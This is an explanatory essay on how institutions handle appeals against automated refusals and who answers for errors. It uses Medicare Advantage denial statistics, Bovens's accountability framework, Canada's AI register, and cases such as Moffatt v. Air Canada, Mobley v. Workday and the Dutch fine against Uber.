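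Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 300 of the wrongly refused and 100 of the rightly refused appeal, and the agency decides every appeal correctly, 75 percent of appeals succeed, although only 10 percent of the refusals were wrong. If the agency had wrongly refused 5,000 people and the same 400 had appealed, the success rate would still be 75 percent.

Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *s* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and no mistake survives an appeal, then:

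share of refusals that were wrong = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5 percent of denials were appealed and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded, so about 9 percent of all denials were overturned. We can't tell from appeals how many of the other 88.5 percent were wrong. The true share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 9 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98 percent, if every one was wrong. Even the 9 percent is uncertain, since some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends in a missing document.

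Estimating *u* requires examining denials that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General had experts review a random sample of 250 advance-approval denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80 percent of appeals succeeded that year, so treating the success rate as the error rate would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold. People with strong cases are apparently much more likely to appeal.

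The sample is small and old, but if the 13 percent rate held in 2024, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million requests denied that year would have met the rules. Missing paperwork doesn't explain all of these mistakes. Reviewers for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* found that insurers sometimes asked for more records when the patient's existing ones were sufficient.

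A low success rate can also mislead. YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6 percent of the complaints it ruled on, while the online retailer SHEIN did so in 93.5 percent. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive weaker complaints or be less willing to admit its mistakes. Because each company reviews its own decisions, we can't tell from the figures which of these explains the difference.

### Review before a decision or appeal afterward

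Suppose a caseworker at the agency with 10,000 refusals spends ten minutes checking each one before it goes out, or about 1,700 hours in total. If she catches 40 percent of the 1,000 mistakes, she helps 400 people, one for about every four hours of work. The 400 appeals, at an hour each, would take only 400 hours and would help 300 people.

Appeals seem to take less time than reviewing refusals beforehand, partly because applicants do much of the work. If each applicant spends five hours finding documents and writing letters, together they spend 2,000 hours, which is more than the agency saves. However, caseworkers who review refusals beforehand also reverse some correct ones, which the comparison leaves out.

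If approvals go out immediately, early review delays only the refusals, perhaps by a day or two. An appeal delays only the people who file one, but usually for much longer. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. Waiting that long to get a social media account back is unpleasant, but a family that goes two months without food aid can lose its home. Henry reports that the inspector general linked a longer wait for rehabilitation to less recovery for a patient with a brain injury.

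US constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare, because a family may have nothing else to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need.

Early review covers people who would never appeal, which is the strongest argument for it. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40 percent of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and only one in ten of those who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. Others may not appeal because they are too ill or too busy, or because they fear annoying an institution they depend on. Platforms can also penalize people who complain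 too often. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints in six months, nearly all at YouTube. The platform decides which complaints are unfounded, though some of those users were no doubt abusing the system.

An institution that can't review every refusal can still make appeals depend less on the applicant's persistence. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this may encourage insurers to look more carefully the first time. It could also help explain why patients win appeals more often in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid or on HealthCare.gov. A benefits agency could copy that rule and keep paying people while their appeals are pending. It could also check other files for the same mistake whenever an appeal succeeds.

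## Who answers for an automated decision

A successful appeal corrects one refusal, but it doesn't oblige anyone to explain the mistake, repair the harm or fix the system. Suppose a county buys software that reads pay stubs and recommends whether to grant food aid. The supplier updates it in March, and the new version treats two weeks' pay as one week's. A father who earns $900 every two weeks now appears to earn twice as much, so the software recommends a refusal. A caseworker with 90 files to finish that day confirms it. By the time the father wins his appeal in June, his family has gone without $1,500 in aid.

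The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens offers a way to work out who owes the family what. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a manager. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The county's mistake involves at least four of these relationships:

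| Who must explain | What they must explain | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Why the update misread the pay stub, and how it tested the update | The county, under the contract | Repairs at its own cost, damages, loss of the contract |
| County agency | Why it refused this family | The family and the appeal judge | Paying the missing aid, rechecking other files |
| Director who approved the system | Why she trusted it, and who was checking updates | The county's elected board and its auditor | Reprimand, loss of authority over the system |
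| Caseworker | What she looked at before confirming | Her supervisor | Retraining, discipline |

Only the agency answers to the family directly, and it can't explain the refusal properly if its contract lets the supplier change the software without telling anyone. Bovens's definition doesn't require anyone to repair the harm. The county could reprimand the director and still not pay the family its $1,500, so a policy has to provide for repayment separately.

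### Many hands and the nearest employee

The supplier didn't test its update on two-week pay. The director approved the software after a trial on 200 old files and didn't arrange any later tests. The purchasing office accepted the supplier's standard terms, and the caseworker never opened the pay stub. Each can truthfully say that the family would have received its aid if somebody else had been more careful.

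The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The problem differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to deserve blame. In the county, several people had some control.

Bovens describes several ways to deal with the problem of many hands. Outsiders can hold the whole organization responsible, hold its head responsible for everything the staff do, or hold each person responsible for their own part. Pursuing the organization would be best for the family, who then wouldn't need to find out who did what. But taxpayers would bear the cost, and perhaps nobody in the office would change anything. Judging each person's part is fairer, but it takes an investigation that few outsiders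 could carry out. The county could combine these approaches by paying the family at once and working out the blame afterward.

An office that starts with individuals will often start with the caseworker, because her name is on the refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame and protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel showed only that a signal had been sent to close a valve, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

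The caseworker may still deserve some blame. Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, in which they ask whether other competent people would have done the same in her place. The county could give ten of her colleagues the father's file, mixed in with 89 other files, and the same deadline she had. If nine of them also confirm the refusal, disciplining her won't prevent the next mistaken refusal. If nine of them instead open the pay stub and catch the mistake, her supervisor has good reason to talk to her.

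Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, argues that institutions switch between two excuses, saying either that the system acted by itself or that a person made the decision, depending on which does them less harm. The temptation is real, but either account may be true in a given case. The better test is whether the institution said the same thing before anything went wrong. A county that told its board the software would need no staff time can't easily claim later that its caseworkers carefully checked every result.

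### Named officials and the right to inspect

Because many people can contribute to an automated decision, Canada's federal government names one senior official in advance to answer for the system. Under the 2023 text of its directive, this is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system, unless the head of the department names someone else. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the official's duties include testing the data for bias, monitoring results, consulting the department's lawyers from the start and making sure that people receive explanations. The Government of Canada says the questionnaire that sets the system's impact level asks for the official's name. Riskier systems also need approval at a higher level.

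This makes it hard for a department to say that nobody was in charge. But the assistant deputy minister answers mainly to other officials, since the Treasury Board decides on any consequences. Someone the system wrongly refused can challenge the refusal but can't make her explain why she thought the testing was good enough. She may also have moved to another department by the time anyone asks.

A named official can explain little if the supplier controls all the evidence. The directive requires a right to test proprietary software, and it requires suppliers to deliver every released version to the department, which must keep it safe. If the county had a similar term, an investigator could run the father's pay stub through the February and March versions and find the fault in minutes. If the county didn't have the old versions, the supplier could fix the software in May and then truthfully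 report that the software reads the stub correctly.

A company that runs a large language model on its own servers is unlikely to give a buyer a copy. The buyer could instead ask the company to keep old versions available for two years, record what each version produced and announce updates before they take effect. A parish with a $40-a-month subscription can't negotiate any of this, but it can save the documents it submits and the answers it receives. Saving these records costs almost nothing, and they are often the most useful evidence.

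Regulators increasingly expect companies to understand the automated tools they buy. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warned a company that was planning to use an AI tool to score and rank job applicants' CVs. The company said that people would make every final decision and that the tool was audited periodically. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the authority's October 2026 guidance draws on that warning and holds that a company remains responsible for a tool even if its parent group developed it. Under the guidance, a statement about periodic reviews isn't enough without documented audits that others can verify. The warning was not a penalty, but it makes things difficult for a company that can't inspect its own software.

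### What public registers show

Canada published its first federal register of AI systems on November 28, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) counts more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use. Each entry gives the system's purpose, its current or intended use and whether the government built it in-house, according to CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station.

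The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025) records a commitment to a register with information about the data each system uses, how its developers trained the model, and what the department does about accuracy, bias and accountability. The first version, which only had to use existing information, delivers less than that. Officials assembled it from sources such as impact assessments, answers to questions in Parliament and access-to-information requests, then asked departments to check it. The government calls it a "minimum viable product" and planned public consultations in 2026 to improve it.

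A register compiled this way is most likely to miss systems that nobody has asked about, which may be the ones that most need attention. It also covers only AI, so it might omit a harmful formula that officials wrote themselves.

New York State law requires the state's technology office to post an inventory of agencies' automated decision-making tools every December 30, and agencies must submit their information at least 60 days earlier. Public.Law's *Automated decision-making tool inventory* (2025) reproduces the section, which requires agencies to report each tool's purpose and uses but leaves other details to the office. The section doesn't require the name of a responsible official, an error rate or the number of people affected. The office may withhold information that would endanger computer security or that the state's freedom of information law exempts. A 2022 New York City law requires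 a separate annual report in which agencies describe the data their tools use and, where feasible, name outside suppliers.

Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability, because publishing information doesn't require anyone to answer questions about it. The father would learn from a register that the county uses software to read pay stubs. He might then ask about it in his appeal, but he wouldn't know from the register that the March update was faulty. A register would be more useful if each entry gave a contact who had to reply, the date of the last update and the share of appeals that succeed, though that share is not an error rate.

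### When a company blames its chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused him the lower fare because its policy didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

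In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of it against another. It awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

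The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind courts, and it concerned careless advice rather than a decision about Moffatt. Still, the reasoning would apply to most companies that use software to communicate with customers. An institution that benefits from a tool is also responsible for the tool's errors.

The same reasoning is less certain to help someone who relied on a government chatbot. Air Canada could lawfully have given Moffatt the discount, but an agency usually can't pay a benefit that the statute doesn't allow, whatever answer its software gave the applicant. Joseph Pintarich, the Australian taxpayer, relied on an official letter and lost his case. A legislature could protect people like him by requiring agencies to cover losses caused by their wrong advice.

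### Mobley v. Workday

Air Canada blamed its software, but Workday, which sells recruitment software, says its customers make the decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform over seven years and every employer rejected him. *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech* (Duffy, 2025) reports that he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. The short gap suggests that nobody read the application, but a simple rule based on one answer on the form could have rejected him as quickly as AI.

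Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants joined him later. Their main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Workday calls the claims false. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process".

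In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday* continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she held that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Mondaq's *Mobley v Workday Court Holds AI Service Providers Could Be Directly Liable* explains that she distinguished Workday's tools from spreadsheets and email, to which employers delegate no responsibility. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her ruling, which also relied on the allegation that Workday's software does more than apply an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". A supplier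 whose filter only rejects applicants without a forklift license might therefore have a better defense.

Suppose a supplier's hiring model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know. The employers could say they never chose that criterion, and without the agent theory the supplier could say it never hired anyone. The theory allows the supplier to be held liable, and employers remain liable too, so a rejected applicant may be able to sue both.

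Judge Lin made several more rulings in 2026:

- In March, she held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this unsurprising, but two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the opposite, so Workday could still win the point on appeal. In July the judge refused to let it appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
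- On June 1, Workday won a ruling that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data.
- On June 22, she let the claims under California law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she also kept a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a stand-in for disability. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and struck a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the court had not authorized either addition.

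The June 22 ruling matters for suppliers because it makes an agent under California law liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable. The privilege ruling weakens accountability. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the applicants can't see the results. Without the privilege, though, companies might test less, because every bad result could become evidence against them. A fair compromise might be to let a company keep its tests private only if it doesn't cite them in its defense.

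None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. At that stage the judge mostly had to assume that the applicants' allegations were true and ask whether the law would then give them a claim.

The current dispute is over whether the plaintiffs can sue Workday as a group. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to leave people uninformed. More than 15,000 people joined. Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on age, race, sex and disability, arguing that individual suits would be unrealistically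 expensive.

Workday opposed that request on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The suit concerns three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits a job, and find past applicants for new openings. Workday says each customer turns them on and configures them, and that two different companies built them. In Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, Workday says most customers have never used the résumé comparison. It also argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI scored them.

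Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason to doubt that AI caused every rejection. It is much weaker evidence that the features were fair where employers used them, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Testing their fairness would require comparing how the software scored older and younger applicants for the same jobs, and Workday says the data the two sides exchanged contains no ages.

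Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she rules for Workday, the company could still be liable as an agent, but few people could afford to prove that a particular employer's settings kept them from getting a particular job.

### What regulators can do

A regulator can demand records that an applicant would never see. On November 11, 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, chose automated recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated action. The board says the action will cover tools that screen candidates. It will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information.

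National regulators choose whether to join a coordinated action and do their own work, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) then combines the results, according to its *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*. Mondaq's *Transparency Back In The Spotlight* (2026) reports that 25 authorities joined the 2026 action on transparency and that they could either open enforcement cases or only gather facts. An employer in one country might therefore face an investigation while a competitor in another country only fills in a questionnaire.

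Regulatory action will help most if it examines what recruiters do rather than company policies. British employers told the Information Commissioner's Office that managers checked the scores, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. A regulator could ask 50 employers how long recruiters spent on each of the last 200 candidates they rejected, then publish the results, which no single applicant could obtain.

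Uber's case shows that penalties can be severe and slow to arrive. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company nearly €825 million for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The complaint, from more than 170 drivers, had reached the French regulator in 2020, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and the conduct dated from 2018 to 2022. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that Uber has since changed its practices and appealed.

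Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That small number also weakens Uber's defense, because the cases would have been cheap to review. If a careful half-hour review cost €20, all 126 would have cost about €2,500. Reviewing the temporary suspensions, which the fine also covers, would have cost more, but probably far less than €825 million.

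Courts often reduce such fines on appeal, and the drivers don't receive the money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate suit for compensation. A driver who lost her income in 2019 may therefore wait eight years or more before she receives anything.

American applicants depend more on private suits. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting Mobley but had not sued an employer over AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). However, some accounts count as an AI case one that the commission settled in 2023 against a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. An April 2025 executive order required federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private suits are also rare, perhaps because many applicants don't know that an employer used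 AI.

### Why churches are harder to hold to account

If a Catholic diocese in the United States ranks job applicants with software that marks down older people, an applicant for an accounting job can sue for age discrimination, but an applicant for a job teaching religion probably can't. In *Hosanna-Tabor* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars ministers from suing their churches for employment discrimination, and in 2020 it applied this rule to Catholic school teachers who taught religion.

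The teacher might sue the supplier instead, since under *Mobley*, an agent is liable for its own conduct. The supplier would presumably reply that a court can't examine its ranking without examining how the church chooses its ministers. Whether that defense would succeed appears to be unsettled.

Church autonomy has a good justification, because a judge who had to decide whether a model had picked the best pastor would need a view on what makes a good pastor, and governments shouldn't have one. The justification is much weaker when the software has misread a date of birth. But a court can't always tell a religious judgment from a software error without hearing the case, which the rule is meant to prevent.

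American courts generally refuse to review whether a church was right to expel a member. A family has no legal right to a parish's own charity, so it usually has no grounds to sue if software wrongly puts it last on the list. But when a church agency distributes aid with government money, the government can require fair treatment, records and audits as a condition of the grant.

The GDPR applies to churches, but Article 91 lets those that already had comprehensive data protection rules keep them if they match the regulation's standards. Such a church may also have its own independent supervisory authority. Germany's Catholic dioceses use this option, and their law has a rule on automated decisions much like the GDPR's Article 22. An applicant there has similar formal rights but complains to a church regulator, and the EDPB's action might not apply to her case.

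Churches therefore have to supply most of the accountability themselves. Catholic law provides some of it. Canon 51 requires a written decree that decides a matter to give at least a summary of the reasons, and canons 1734 and 1737 let someone who objects ask whoever issued the decree to change it and then appeal to a superior. But a parish's refusal to pay a family's rent for a month may not count as a formal decree, and few families would know to challenge it. Vatican City's AI commission isn't an independent forum either.

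In a self-governing Baptist congregation, the members can question the pastor and replace him. That works for a dispute over the budget, but a mother the church refused to help may not be a member, and she may not want 150 people to discuss her debts. The church could instead ask a neighboring congregation to name two people to hear such complaints in private. It would have to show them the file and the software's output, and agree in advance to pay if they found that it had made a mistake.
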